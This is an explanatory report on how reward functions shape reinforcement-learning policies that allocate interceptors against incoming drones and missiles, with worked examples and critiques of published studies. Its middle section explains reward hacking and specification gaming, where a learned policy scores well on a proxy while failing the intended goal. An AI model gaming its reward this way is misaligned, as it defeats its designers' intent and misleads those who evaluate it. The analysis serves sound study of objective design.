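# Reward specification for learned resource-allocation policies in military defence

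## What does a learned defence-allocation policy decide, and what does its reward tell it?

A learned defence-allocation policy is a rule for assigning a limited stock of defensive weapons to incoming threats such as drones or missiles. Engineers build a simulated attack and choose a reward function, the formula that computes a numerical score. Reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods in machine learning, then adjusts the rule over many simulated attacks to raise that score, so nobody writes the rule by hand. A commander's wishes affect the rule only to the extent that someone has written them into the reward function or the simulator.

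Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated a typical case. Fifty explosive drones fly towards an area with three protected zones of unequal value. The defence has four effectors (means of stopping a threat), which here are ground weapons that must turn to aim and recharge after firing. The simulation moves in steps of a tenth of a second, and each decision assigns every effector one drone to aim at. Four weapons cannot stop all fifty drones in time, so some drones, called leakers, will get through, and the choice of targets largely determines which ones.

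The policy makes only that choice. It does not aim the weapons or steer anything, and people decide beforehand where to place the effectors and how much each zone is worth.

### The assignment problem

Operations researchers have studied this kind of choice since the 1950s as the weapon-target assignment problem. In its basic form, as *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* sets it out, a planner assigns n weapons to m targets so that the total expected value of the surviving targets is as small as possible. In symbols, the planner minimises

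Σⱼ Vⱼ · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

where Vⱼ is the value of target j, pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 otherwise. The product is the chance that target j survives everything aimed at it. In a defensive problem the "targets" are the incoming missiles, and Vⱼ stands for the harm that each could do.

Because a threat's chances of surviving each shot multiply, a second weapon fired at it reduces the expected loss by less than the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every weapon has a 70% chance of success. One shot at a threat with a value of 10 cuts the expected loss from 10 to 3, and a second cuts it from 3 to 0.9, a reduction of 2.1. Firing the second weapon at an untouched threat with a value of 4 would reduce the expected loss by 2.8. The second weapon should therefore go to the lesser threat, and how readily it does so depends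 on the values someone has assigned to the threats.

Bellman's *On the Optimal Use of Guided Missiles* (1956) applied dynamic programming to the allocation of missiles, but histories of the problem usually begin with Manne's *A Target-Assignment Problem* (1958), which described a probabilistic, nonlinear model and showed that a linear programme would ordinarily come close to its solution. Mobility Engineering's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, a summary of a dissertation by Alexander Kline, credits Manne, for example. The attribution is further complicated by *On Optimum Target Assignments*, a note that followed Manne's paper in the same journal and refers to "Flood's target-assignment model".

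The problem is hard to solve exactly. With 20 different weapons and 20 targets, there are 20²⁰ possible assignments, about 10²⁶. Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large instance in reasonable time, and most mathematicians doubt one exists. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms* stated that no exact method handled even the 20-by-20 case. That statement is now out of date. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, cite exact and large-scale methods for one-shot instances from as recently as 2025. The size of the problem is therefore a weaker reason for using machine learning than it used to be.

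A better reason is that the defence has to make decisions over time. The static problem covers a single exchange. In the dynamic problem, the defence may hold weapons back for a second wave, or fire, look at what survived and fire again. Callero (1967), in *An Adaptive Command and Control System Utilizing Heuristic Learning Processes*, gave a small example. Two missile sites can both reach an attacker heading for town A. If the second site fires now, A is safer. But that site may also have to protect towns B and C later, and having fewer missiles left can make the total loss larger. Callero observed that the effect of a choice on the final loss generally cannot be measured when the choice is made.

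### The engagement as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning requires the engagement to be expressed in a standard mathematical form, the Markov decision process. The state describes the situation at one moment. In the stylised model of Chen and colleagues, the state is the set of threats still active, and the action is the number of effectors sent at each of those threats in the current round. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. If a single shot at threat i fails with probability qᵢ, the threat survives x independent shots with probability qᵢ raised to the power x. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

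In the drone scene, the policy receives noisy position readings, uncertain guesses about each drone's payload, and the readiness of the four weapons, but not the true state. Its action is a list of four drones, one per weapon, so the first step has 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible actions.

After each step the environment returns a reward, a single number. In Palmas's simulation it is zero while nothing hits a protected zone and negative when something does. One simulated attack from start to finish is an episode, and training tries to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode with later rewards usually counting for less:

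G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Palmas used 0.998, at which a loss 100 steps ahead keeps about 82% of its weight. At 0.9 the same loss would keep less than 0.01%, and training would barely reward saving a weapon to prevent it. Engineers often choose γ to keep learning stable, but it is also part of the objective because it determines how much future rewards and losses count.

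The policy is the rule that maps what the system observes to an action. Training begins with a poor policy, often one close to random. The simulator runs episodes, and the learning algorithm compares the returns that followed different actions and shifts the policy towards the actions that did better. Palmas trained for 80 million steps, or about three months of uninterrupted attack if each step is one tick of the simulation. No armed force could gather that much experience from real engagements. Callero made much the same point about nuclear war in 1967, and added that a trained rule's performance in a real attack would depend critically on how well the training model had matched that attack. The simulator is therefore part of what the designers specify, along with the reward.

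### From exact methods and fixed rules to learned policies

Dynamic programming, the method Bellman applied in 1956, solves such a process exactly by working backwards. It computes the best return still achievable from every state, and the right action is the one that leads to the best next state on average. The number of states makes this difficult. Even in Chen and colleagues' sparse model, where a threat is either active or not, 50 threats give 2⁵⁰ states, about 10¹⁵, without including positions, ammunition or the condition of the defended sites.

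The older workaround is a rule of thumb: a battery might engage anything within range, or always take the nearest threat. Such rules are fast and predictable, and a site that follows one need not wait for orders, but according to Callero, the defence cannot adapt as the attack develops. More elaborate rules score each pairing of interceptor and threat by a weighted sum of distance, speed, threat level and mission relevance, then pick the best-scoring assignment. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, call the weights brittle and dependent on the scenario, and point out that the sum treats every pairing as independent of the others.

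Callero's answer was an early learning program that scored each feasible allocation with a weighted sum of features of the defence and adjusted the weights over successive simulated attacks. About thirty years later, in *Missile Defense and Interceptor Allocation by Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas, Homer and colleagues formulated missile defence as a Markov decision process, found it intractable by exact methods, and replaced the table of state values with a trained approximation. Operations researchers tend to call this approach approximate dynamic programming, while computer scientists tend to call it reinforcement learning. Bertsekas, in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, treats "neuro-dynamic programming" and "reinforcement learning" as names for the same family of methods.

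In *Determination of Fire Control Policies via Approximate Dynamic Programming*, Davis compares an approximate method with an exact one on a problem small enough to solve both ways. In the baseline scenario, the approximate method fell an average of 7.74% short of the exact optimum. It took a few minutes, while the exact method took 12 hours. Davis reports high-quality decisions for a majority of states, not all of them, and nobody can make this comparison on problems too large for the exact method.

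Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the approximator, so the policy can take in raw lists of positions and weapon states. Nearly all the computing happens in training, so a trained network can produce an assignment almost at once. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Decentralized Weapon Target Assignment and Guidance* (2024), each interceptor uses a learned policy to choose its own target, and the reward pools the whole team's results to encourage cooperation. The scheme beat a greedy rule in simulation.

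Greedy rules vary in strength as baselines, though, and Chen and colleagues give some reason for caution about assuming that learning is needed. They prove that spreading fire evenly over the surviving threats, regardless of how hard each is to stop, is optimal when the threats are identical or when the defence has only two shots per round. In their numerical tests, simple greedy rules that do use the difficulty of each threat came close to the optimum across mixed attacks. Their model leaves out geometry, turning times, sensor noise and any difference in value between defended sites. The case for deep reinforcement learning rests on those complications, and beating a crude rule is not enough to establish it.

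### The objective, the reward and the metric

The word "objective" can mean at least three things in this work, and using it for all of them causes much confusion. The intended objective is what the commander or designer wants defended, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward is the formula used in training. The metric is what the evaluators measure afterwards.

Even the first of these is rarely a single obvious quantity. Chen and colleagues vary the goal while keeping the threats, weapons and probabilities the same. A ship's crew expecting another wave may want to minimise the expected time to clear the current one. If a single hit would be fatal, the better goal is to maximise the probability of stopping every threat before a deadline, since partial success is worth little. A defender short of ammunition may most want to avoid wasting shots on threats already shot down. A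 commander could not work out which goal is right by adding computing power. Chen and colleagues recommend one greedy rule for the first two goals and a different one for the third.

Callero's system predates the modern reward function, but it has the same three layers and shows how they can differ. The stated goal was to minimise the cumulative loss of target value. The program pursued this indirectly, by choosing the allocation that seemed to weaken the "defense posture" least, where posture meant the system's ability to prevent both present and future loss. Callero then judged the trained program by the targets it lost in test attacks. Posture was a reasonable proxy, since the real goal gave no usable signal when the program had to choose an allocation.

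Evaluation metrics can also measure things a commander doesn't want for their own sake. Palmas trained on damage but also reported how long the effectors stayed locked on to a target and how heavily the policy used them. If evaluators measure only the reward, however, a good result confirms that training worked but not that the reward was the right one.

### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for all or part of the intended objective. Defence posture was one, and the number of drones shot down is another if the real aim is to keep people alive. Reward hacking is gaining reward in a way that fails the intended objective. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for nearly the same thing, behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had by then collected around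 60 examples from across artificial intelligence. They attribute such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than to a defect in the learning algorithm. They argue that a stronger algorithm can make matters worse, because it may find a loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

The wider principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who stated a version of it in 1975. A measure that tracks a goal well under ordinary conditions tends to stop tracking it once people or algorithms optimise hard for the measure.

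*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when a proxy reward is hackable. For a given environment and set of policies, a proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward if the set contains two policies, one with the higher expected return under the proxy and the other with the higher expected return under the true reward.

In an invented example, policy A destroys nine out of ten drones on average, and the tenth usually hits a hospital. Policy B destroys six, and the other four land in empty fields. Counting drones destroyed ranks A above B even though A leads to more harm to people, so the count is a hackable proxy under this definition.

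Less obvious proxies also fail, and a modest error in one asset's value can be enough. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans three rooms, but the same arithmetic applies to three defended sites. If the proxy counts the sites equally and their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, no harm follows, because the proxy ranks saving any two sites above saving one, and any two are in fact worth more than the other. If the last value is 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it still ranks saving the two lesser sites above saving the third, although they are worth 2.5 together and the third is worth 3.

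Their general result is stricter still. Over the set of all policies that may act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant and so ranks nothing. This alone proves rather little about a particular defence system. It establishes that the two rewards otherwise rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, but training may never come near that pair. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. The theorem does show, however, that a simplified reward is not safe merely because it roughly agrees with the true objective.

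### What is publicly known about use

The learned policies described above all come from simulation. Palmas offers his as a "decision-support tool" that would rank threats for a human operator, who could approve or change the ranking. He lists trials in a closed-loop testbed or a live environment as future work. Autenrieb and Ostermann, at the German Aerospace Center, write that the deployment of learned methods in safety-critical missions is limited because they need large amounts of training data and their results are hard to interpret. Their alternative, which uses a large language model to make the assignments without preset weights, also runs only in simulation.

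None of this work confirms that any armed force uses a learned allocation policy in a fielded air-defence system. It does not rule that out either, since a military that used one might well keep it secret.

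## How is damage turned into a reward?

The simulator records which threats the defence stopped during a simulated attack, which got through and what they hit. The reward function reduces that record to a number, and published work on defence allocation does this in four main ways. In the table below, zⱼ is 1 if threat j gets through and 0 if the defence stops it, eⱼ is the threat's explosive power, and v(j) is the value of whatever it hits. The value of asset k is vₖ, and sₖ is 1 if the asset survives the attack and 0 if it does not.

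| What the reward counts | Return over one episode, without discounting |
|---|---|
| Threats intercepted | Σⱼ (1 − zⱼ) |
| Leakers | −Σⱼ zⱼ |
| Value-weighted damage | −Σⱼ zⱼ · eⱼ · v(j) |
| Value of surviving assets | Σₖ vₖ · sₖ |

Rewarding interceptions and penalising leakers rank all policies in the same order when the number of threats is fixed. If fifty drones attack, for example, the two returns always differ by fifty. The rankings can differ when the defence's choices change the number of threats. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Comparing Firing Solutions* (Summers, 2017), a thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, models some ballistic missiles that split into three if the defence does not destroy them in mid-course. A reward for interceptions would give 1 for stopping such a missile before it splits and up to 3 for waiting, an incentive to wait that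 a penalty for leakers does not create.

Merkulov, Iceland and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cooperative Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment in a Multiagent Engagement*, maximise the number of evaders intercepted. In their simulation, a first wave of pursuers goes after preassigned evaders, and a second wave follows to intercept the survivors. The learned policy chooses intermediate points for the second wave to fly towards, so that each pursuer can still switch between several evaders once the results of the first wave are known. The reward uses predicted probabilities of interception. This should make the training signal much less dependent on luck, but the signal is then only as accurate as the predictions. The learned policy performed only slightly better than a greedy rule. Since every evader counts the same, the objective suits an attack in which all the threats would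 do similar harm.

### Rewarding kills or rewarding survival

The choice between these forms is much older than deep reinforcement learning. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, separate two kinds of objective. A target-based objective puts values on the incoming threats and minimises the total value of those that survive, as in the basic assignment problem described earlier. An asset-based objective puts values on the defended assets and maximises the total value of the assets that survive. In its simpler form, where all interceptors are alike, the asset-based objective is to maximise

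Σₖ vₖ · Πᵢ (1 − πᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^xᵢ)

where the product runs over the missiles heading for asset k. Here pᵢ is the chance that one interceptor stops missile i, xᵢ is the number of interceptors sent at it, and πᵢ is the chance that the missile destroys the asset if nothing stops it. The terms multiply because the asset has to survive every missile.

If only one missile heads for each asset, the two objectives are equivalent, because stopping the missile saves the asset. The missile's value is then the asset's value times πᵢ. The objectives differ when several missiles head for the same asset, because stopping nine out of ten may not save it.

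*The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, by Hosein and Athans, gives an example in which an allocation that comes close to maximising the expected number of surviving assets leaves some of them undefended. Ten assets each have a value of 1, ten missiles head for each asset, and the defence has 200 interceptors. An interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping a missile, and a missile that gets through has an 80% chance of destroying its asset. Their algorithm assigns no interceptors to three of the assets, 20 to a fourth and 30 to each of the other six. The expected number of surviving assets is 5.30, and Hosein and Athans show that no allocation can do better than 5.36.

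The obvious alternative is to send two interceptors at every missile. The table compares the two allocations under each form of reward. All the figures except 5.30 were calculated for this report from the same probabilities.

| Expected result | Two interceptors per missile | Hosein and Athans's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles intercepted | 91.0 | 67.5 |
| Leakers | 9.0 | 32.5 |
| Damage, adding up every destructive hit | 7.2 | 26.0 |
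| Assets surviving | 4.74 | 5.30 |

The even spread does much better on three of the four measures. Abandoning three of the assets does better only on the count of surviving assets. Hosein and Athans call this strategy a preferential defence. They call it a subtractive defence to shoot down as many of the most dangerous threats as possible.

The result follows from how a single asset's chance of survival rises with the number of interceptors. An asset facing ten missiles has practically no chance of surviving without interceptors. One interceptor per missile raises that chance to about 6%, two to 47%, and three to 80%. The first ten interceptors therefore add far less than the next ten. Under a target-based objective, the first interceptor sent at a missile always adds the most, so there is never a reason to hold interceptors back until an asset can be defended properly.

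This also makes an asset-based reward harder to learn from. A policy that has started to defend a heavily attacked asset, but not yet well enough, gets almost no extra reward. A preferential defence also needs more information, because the system has to know where each missile is heading. Hosein and Athans conclude that a subtractive defence is the best option without this information, so an asset-based reward offers little benefit if the sensors cannot provide it.

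### The drone-swarm study

Palmas's simulation from the previous section, with fifty drones, four effectors and three protected zones, uses value-weighted damage. The zones have values of 2, 5 and 10. For each drone that hits a zone, Palmas multiplies the drone's explosive power by the zone's value, then adds up the results and makes the total negative. The reward includes no penalty for firing. His hand-written comparison rule codes low, medium and high explosive power as 1, 2 and 3. If the reward uses the same scale, it falls by 2 when a low-power drone hits the least valuable zone and by 30 when a high-power drone hits the most valuable one.

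Palmas describes the aim as protecting the zones, but in Hosein and Athans's terms the formula is target-based. Each drone has a value equal to its explosive power times the value of the zone it will hit, and the damage is the total value of the drones that get through. No zone is ever destroyed in this formula, so a tenth hit on a zone adds as much damage as the first. This may suit a spread-out area such as a supply depot, but it fits a single radar badly, because one hit might put the radar out of action and the rest would hardly matter.

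Each hit is penalised separately, so how much a zone matters in training depends on its size as well as its value. The zones valued at 2, 5 and 10 have radii of 10, 30 and 20 metres, and Palmas writes that the drones' impact points are spread uniformly over the target volume. If "uniformly" means evenly over the ground, the zone valued at 5 accounts for about 52% of the possible damage on average, and the zone valued at 10 for about 46%. A designer who wanted the most valuable zone to dominate the reward would have to check the zones' sizes as well as their values.

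Some of the specification lies outside the reward. Palmas blocks the policy from choosing drones that are already down or have already hit something, so the reward does not have to discourage aiming at them. With this restriction, the algorithm needed about a tenth as much training experience to converge.

For the evaluation, Palmas ran 500 simulated attacks, 100 for each of five random seeds, and compared the learned policy with one hand-written rule.

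| Average over 500 episodes | Hand-written rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 50.34% | 41.30% |
| Time effectors spent locked on a target | 52.87% | 65.59% |
| Weapon use | 54.35% | 62.79% |

The learned policy reduced damage by about 18% relative to the rule. It also kept its weapons locked on for 24% longer and used them 16% more. Palmas reports only a weak negative correlation between damage and either lock-on time or weapon use. Both are therefore poor proxies for preventing damage, even in a simulation where more firing generally creates more chances to stop a drone.

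How much the 18% means depends on the rule used for comparison. Palmas names three strategies that he says real systems commonly use: engaging the closest drone, favouring drones heading for important zones, and greedily minimising the expected loss. He tested against a single combined formula and a policy that picks drones at random, but not against any of the three strategies separately. The lack of a separate test against the greedy rule matters most, because Chen and colleagues found simple greedy rules close to the optimum in their own, simpler model.

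The combined formula also has a problem as printed. It gives each drone a score

(1/e) · Σₖ dₖ / (vₖ · rₖ)

where e is the drone's explosive power, dₖ is its distance from zone k, and vₖ and rₖ are the zone's value and radius. Low scores come first, since the formula adds 1,000 to the score of any drone that is no longer active. Dividing by the value is presumably meant to give important zones more influence, but because the formula then adds up the distances to all the zones, it does the opposite. With Palmas's settings, each metre of distance from the zone valued at 2 affects the score ten times as much as a metre of distance from the zone valued at 10.

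This formula gives a score of 0.92 to a low-power drone about to hit the centre of the least valuable zone and 0.98 to a high-power drone about to hit the centre of the most valuable one, so a defence following the rule would engage the low-power drone first. On the 1-to-3 scale, the low-power drone would do 2 units of damage and the high-power drone would do 30.

Palmas's released code may differ from the printed formula, and his project page mentions an extra step that stops the rule from assigning too many effectors to the same drone. But if the code follows the formula, the learned policy beat a rule with badly misplaced priorities, and the 18% probably overstates its advantage over a sensible rule.

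The comparison also has narrower limits. The training and test attacks came from the same simulator, every attack had fifty drones, and the zones and effectors never moved. Palmas says the policy adapts to different drone densities without retraining, but these 500 episodes could not have tested that.

### Dividing by the worst case

Some swarms carry more explosive than others, so the possible damage varies between attacks. Palmas therefore divides the rewards in each episode by the damage that would result if every drone reached its target. The undiscounted return then always lies between −1, for the worst possible outcome, and 0, for no damage. Neural networks tend to learn more reliably when the numbers they learn from stay in a fixed range.

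Dividing by the maximum possible damage makes the same damage reduce the reward by different amounts in different attacks. If an attack could do at most 100 units of damage, 10 units reduce the reward by 0.1. If it could do 400, the same 10 units reduce it by 0.025. A unit of damage therefore counts four times as much in the smaller attack, although the harm to people in the zone is the same.

Dividing every reward by the same positive number would never change which policy is best. Dividing by a different number in each episode can, but only if the policy has to do worse in some attacks in order to do better in others. Suppose that small attacks, with 100 units of possible damage, and large attacks, with 400, are equally common, and that two policies do the following damage (invented numbers):

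| | Small attack | Large attack | Average damage | Average after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 200 | 105 | 30% |
| Policy B | 40 | 100 | 70 | 32.5% |

Total damage is a third lower under policy B, but training on the divided reward would favour policy A. A policy that could tell small attacks from large ones would avoid this conflict by behaving like A in small attacks and like B in large ones. This combination would be best by either measure, because the divisor is fixed within a single attack and the division only rescales the reward.

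A policy cannot always make that distinction. Its early observations may not show how bad the attack could get, or its network may be too small to learn separate behaviour for each case. The same conflict would arise if ammunition had to last through several attacks, because a weapon saved in one episode would be available in another. In Palmas's simulation, the drones' destinations are hidden and the policy has only uncertain estimates of their payloads, so it cannot determine the divisor exactly.

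The effect there is probably modest, though, because all the swarms have fifty drones drawn from the same distribution. The standard deviation of the possible damage, calculated from the published settings, is between about a tenth and a third of the average, depending on whether every drone heads for a zone or some come down on empty ground, so a fourfold difference would be unusual. The same method would distort the objective much more if the training attacks ranged from five drones to five hundred.

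On his project page, Palmas describes the procedure differently, as normalisation "across the training buffer", the batch of recent experience that the algorithm learns from. If that means dividing everything in the batch by one shared number, large attacks keep their greater weight and the objective stays the same. The two methods can favour different policies, so anyone reproducing the study would need to check the code to see which one was used.

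Some normalisation methods also subtract the average reward. When most steps bring no damage and a few bring a large loss, this turns each step without damage into a small positive reward. If the policy's actions affect the length of an episode, the policy can then collect more reward by prolonging the attack.

### Charging for each loss only once

Summers avoids the problem of paying repeatedly for the same asset. Each asset has a health that starts at 1 and falls in quarters to 0, at which point it is destroyed. The cost of a salvo is

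Σₖ vₖ · (health of asset k before the salvo − health after it)

and the goal is to minimise the expected total over the whole conflict. When the costs are added up, all the intermediate health values cancel. What remains is each asset's value times the health it has lost by the end. Leaving discounting aside, minimising the running cost is therefore the same as maximising the value that survives, but the training signal arrives after every salvo instead of only at the end. Further hits on a destroyed asset cost nothing, which matters here because the simulated attacker cannot see what it has already destroyed and may keep firing at it.

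Summers also uses the discount factor, γ, to represent the defender's uncertainty about how many salvos will come. The expected number is 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.9 means ten salvos on average. Damage in a later salvo counts for less because the conflict may end before then, an assumption a commander could dispute.

The thesis shows how easily an objective can be misstated in words. One sentence has the defender seeking a policy that "minimizes the expected value of the assets remaining", but Summers meant "maximizes". The algorithm uses the cost formula, which has the right sign.

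In simulation, Summers compared policies from approximate dynamic programming with the fixed rules of firing one or two interceptors at every missile. The computed policies did better in short conflicts against sophisticated missiles, but firing one interceptor at each missile did better in long conflicts against simpler ones. The approximation was at fault in the long conflicts, not the cost formula, because a policy that minimised the expected cost would have done at least as well as the fixed rule. Summers discovered this only because the comparison included such a simple rule.

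### Rewarding the way the defence fires

Mouton, Roodt and le Roux (2011), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to the Weapon Assignment Problem in Air Defence*, base the reward on whether the defence stops a threat and how it does so. In their simulation, one aircraft flies straight towards a single defended asset at the centre of a grid, and the policy chooses the order in which four fixed missile stations shoot at it. If all four miss, the aircraft moves one cell closer and the stations try again.

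| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The first station to fire stops the threat | +3 |
| The second, third or fourth stops it | 0 |
| All four miss | −1 |
| The threat reaches the asset | −5 |

Mouton and colleagues wanted the threat eliminated as soon as possible and wanted the station with the best chance of a hit to fire first. They did not penalise a later hit, since they considered it different from what they expected but not "wrong".

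As they describe it, however, the firing order has no effect on whether the asset survives. All four stations shoot in each round unless one of them succeeds, so the chance that the aircraft gets through a round is the product of the four chances of missing, which is the same in any order. A reward based only on the asset's survival would give all 24 possible orders the same expected return, and the policy would have nothing to learn. Only the +3 makes one order better than another. It leads the policy to a solution that the researchers already knew, which suited them because they were using it to check the algorithm.

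Mouton and colleagues also tried other rewards and found that only their relative sizes mattered. They got better results when the penalty for losing the asset was larger than the reward for stopping the threat. In this model that penalty cannot change which order is best, so the improvement presumably came from how the algorithm learned.

### Counting only a perfect defence

*Artificial Intelligence in Combat Decision-making* (Oh, Byeon and colleagues, 2025, preprint) criticises earlier learning studies for maximising the total value of destroyed targets. It argues that this value is hard to assess accurately in combat, whereas anyone can see whether a ship or a launcher has survived. Its objective is the probability that a single platform takes no hits, which requires no values for the threats or the asset.

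This objective gives a reward only at the end and only for complete success, so they train on a substitute. At each step the reward is H · r₁ + r₂, where r₁ is 1 if the defence has intercepted every threat and 0 otherwise, and r₂ is the number of threats intercepted in that step. The second term is a shaping reward, meant to speed up learning. They prove that the substitute ranks policies in the same order as the original objective as H grows without limit, but in practice they choose a finite H by tuning. There is also a small mismatch between the reward and actual damage, because a missile that misses by itself does the platform no harm but does not count as an interception.

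The policy uses a graph neural network, which represents threats, interceptors and the defended platform as linked points. In simulated naval battles with one defended ship, it avoided every hit in 75% of episodes, compared with 67% for the best rule tuned with a genetic algorithm. In ground battles, the figures were 31% and 23%. These results compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the contribution of the reward.

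The criticism of target values is fair for a single ship, whose survival is easier to define than the worth of each destroyed missile. With several assets, though, "no hits at all" is a strange goal. In Hosein and Athans's example, sending two interceptors at every missile gives about a 0.06% chance that all ten assets survive. Abandoning three assets makes that chance practically zero, so a policy that maximises it would spread the interceptors evenly and lose more assets on average. A designer who wants to reward saving some of the assets has to decide how much each one counts, so the reward again needs the asset values that Oh and colleagues were able to leave out.

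## What does a policy that minimises weighted damage protect, and what does it give up?

A policy that minimises the sum of weighted damage allows a loss at one asset when that prevents a larger weighted loss at another. When the defence has too few shots to protect everything well, the policy with the lowest expected damage may leave some assets unprotected. This can be checked by hand in an invented example with three assets.

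### Three assets and three shots

Three assets have values of 10, 5 and 2. One threat is heading for each, and any threat that gets through destroys its asset. The defence has three shots, which it must assign all at once, and each shot has a 70% chance of stopping its threat.

Firing one shot at each threat leaves an expected damage of 0.3 × (10 + 5 + 2) = 5.1. The lowest expected damage possible with three shots is 0.09 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 2 = 4.4, which comes from firing two at the threat to the most valuable asset, one at the threat to the second most valuable, and none at the threat to the least valuable.

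| | One shot at each threat | Two, one and none |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Expected leakers | 0.9 | 1.39 |
| Chance that nothing is hit | 34% | 0% |
| Chance of losing the asset valued at 10 | 30% | 9% |
| Chance of losing the asset valued at 5 | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of losing the asset valued at 2 | 30% | 100% |

The two allocations differ only in the third shot. The first shot at the threat to the most valuable asset cuts the expected damage by 7, and the first shot at the threat to the middle asset cuts it by 3.5. The third shot cuts it by another 2.1 if fired at the first of these threats, or by 1.4 if fired at the threat to the least valuable asset. Hosein and Athans prove that taking the largest reduction each time gives the best allocation whenever each further shot at a threat reduces the damage by less than the one before.

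The policy would instead defend the least valuable asset if it were worth more than 3, because a first shot there would then save more than 2.1. In general, if each of the three shots succeeds with probability p, the least valuable asset goes undefended when its value is less than (1 − p) times that of the most valuable one. If shots succeeded 90% of the time, the threshold would fall from 3 to 1, and the asset, valued at 2, would get a shot. Even without that improvement, it would get the fourth shot if the defence had one. Whether it is defended therefore depends on the number of shots and how often they succeed, as well as on its value.

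Minimising the number of leakers favours the even spread. So does maximising the chance that nothing is hit, because that chance is zero if the defence ignores any threat. The chance of losing all three assets is 2.7% under both allocations, since all three shots would have to miss.

### Preferential defence

This kind of choice is a form of preferential defence, which military planners described long before anyone trained a policy to make such choices. Only one threat heads for each asset here, and one asset goes undefended because the assets differ in value. In Hosein and Athans's ten-asset example, the assets were equal in value, but some went undefended because ten missiles were heading for each.

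*Preferential Strategies*, a report on attack and defence, also assumes that targets have equal value. It states that uneven strategies are preferable to uniform ones under certain assumptions about the weapons and about what the attacker and defender know. Leaving an asset undefended therefore doesn't prove that anyone judged it less important.

Hosein and Athans find that when assets differ in value and in the number of missiles heading for them, the best allocation defends those with large values, few incoming missiles, or both. It defends an asset facing many missiles only if the asset's value is very large, and the asset then needs several interceptors per missile. If all the missiles heading for a defended asset are equally dangerous, the numbers of interceptors assigned to each should differ by at most one. Extra interceptors against some missiles do little to make up for having fewer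 against another.

### Sacrificial zones in the drone-swarm study

Palmas reports something similar from his simulation of fifty drones and three zones. He lists "focusing on bottlenecks or sacrificial zones in order to shield high-value targets" among the learned policy's strengths.

His reward gives good reason to expect this. If it uses the 1-to-3 scale for explosive power, a drone that hits the least valuable zone, valued at 2, does at most 6 units of weighted damage, while a drone that hits the most valuable zone, valued at 10, does at least 10. A policy that was given the drones' destinations, and could stop either drone equally well, would therefore always stop the one heading for the most valuable zone. The real policy has to infer the destinations from noisy positions, so it probably favours that zone less strictly.

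In this simulation, a "sacrificial" zone can only mean an undefended one. Each drone's route is fixed before the attack begins, so leaving a zone undefended neither draws drones away from other zones nor attracts extra ones. A human attacker who noticed the neglect might send more drones there, but the damage sum does not account for that.

There is little published evidence that the learned policy sacrifices other zones to protect the most valuable one. Palmas reports the total damage but not the damage to each zone. He illustrates the behaviour with a video and a snapshot from the end of one attack, in which the learned policy has cleared the area around the most valuable zone better than the hand-written rule has. This is consistent with sacrificing the other zones, but we can't tell from one attack how often the policy does so or how much more damage those zones take as a result.

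On his project page, Palmas adds that the policy learned to "hold fire when interception was unlikely". An effector needs half a second to recharge after each shot, so a wasted shot may make it miss a better opportunity. The policy could not have learned to hold fire to save ammunition, because the reward does not penalise firing and the published list of simulation parameters includes no ammunition limit.

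It is unclear how the policy held fire. The page describes each effector as choosing a target "if any", but its diagram of the neural network has 200 outputs, one for each pairing of four effectors and fifty drones, which leaves no separate output for not firing. The policy might have delayed shots by switching an effector's aim between drones, since an effector cannot fire while turning. Palmas does not report how often the policy held fire or how he identified when it did.

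### Failure or instruction?

Whether abandoning the least valuable asset is a failure depends on what the designer meant by the values. Adding up weighted losses treats the weights as exchange rates, so values of 10 and 2 imply that losing the first asset is exactly as bad as losing five assets like the second. A designer who accepts this should also accept the allocation with an expected damage of 4.4. Three shots cannot protect everything, and spreading them evenly would raise the chance of losing the most valuable asset, which could be a hospital, from 9% to 30%.

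But people often use such numbers only to rank things. A designer might enter 10, 5 and 2 to mean "most important, important, least important", and 10, 5 and 3.5 would express the same ranking. With 3.5, the policy uses a shot to defend the last asset, but with 2 it leaves that asset undefended, so a designer who chose 2 without much thought has unknowingly decided not to defend it.

The designer may also believe that every site should get some protection. In this example, raising the lowest-valued site's value above 3 would secure it a shot, but would overstate how bad its loss would be, which could distort other decisions. A separate constraint would express the requirement more directly.

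The same allocation can therefore be a success under one intention and specification gaming under another, and nobody can tell which by watching the policy alone. The policy probably does roughly what Palmas intended, because he gave the zones different values so that it would prioritise, and he presents the shielding of high-value zones as an advantage. He has not shown whether the people responsible for a zone valued at 2 would have agreed to that number after seeing its effect on their zone.

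### Shots without a price

A reward that only sums weighted damage has no penalty for using ammunition. In the three-asset example, firing the third shot reduces weighted damage by 2.1, but this reward would favour firing it even if the reduction were only 0.01. Training on this reward therefore gives a policy no incentive to keep any ammunition in reserve.

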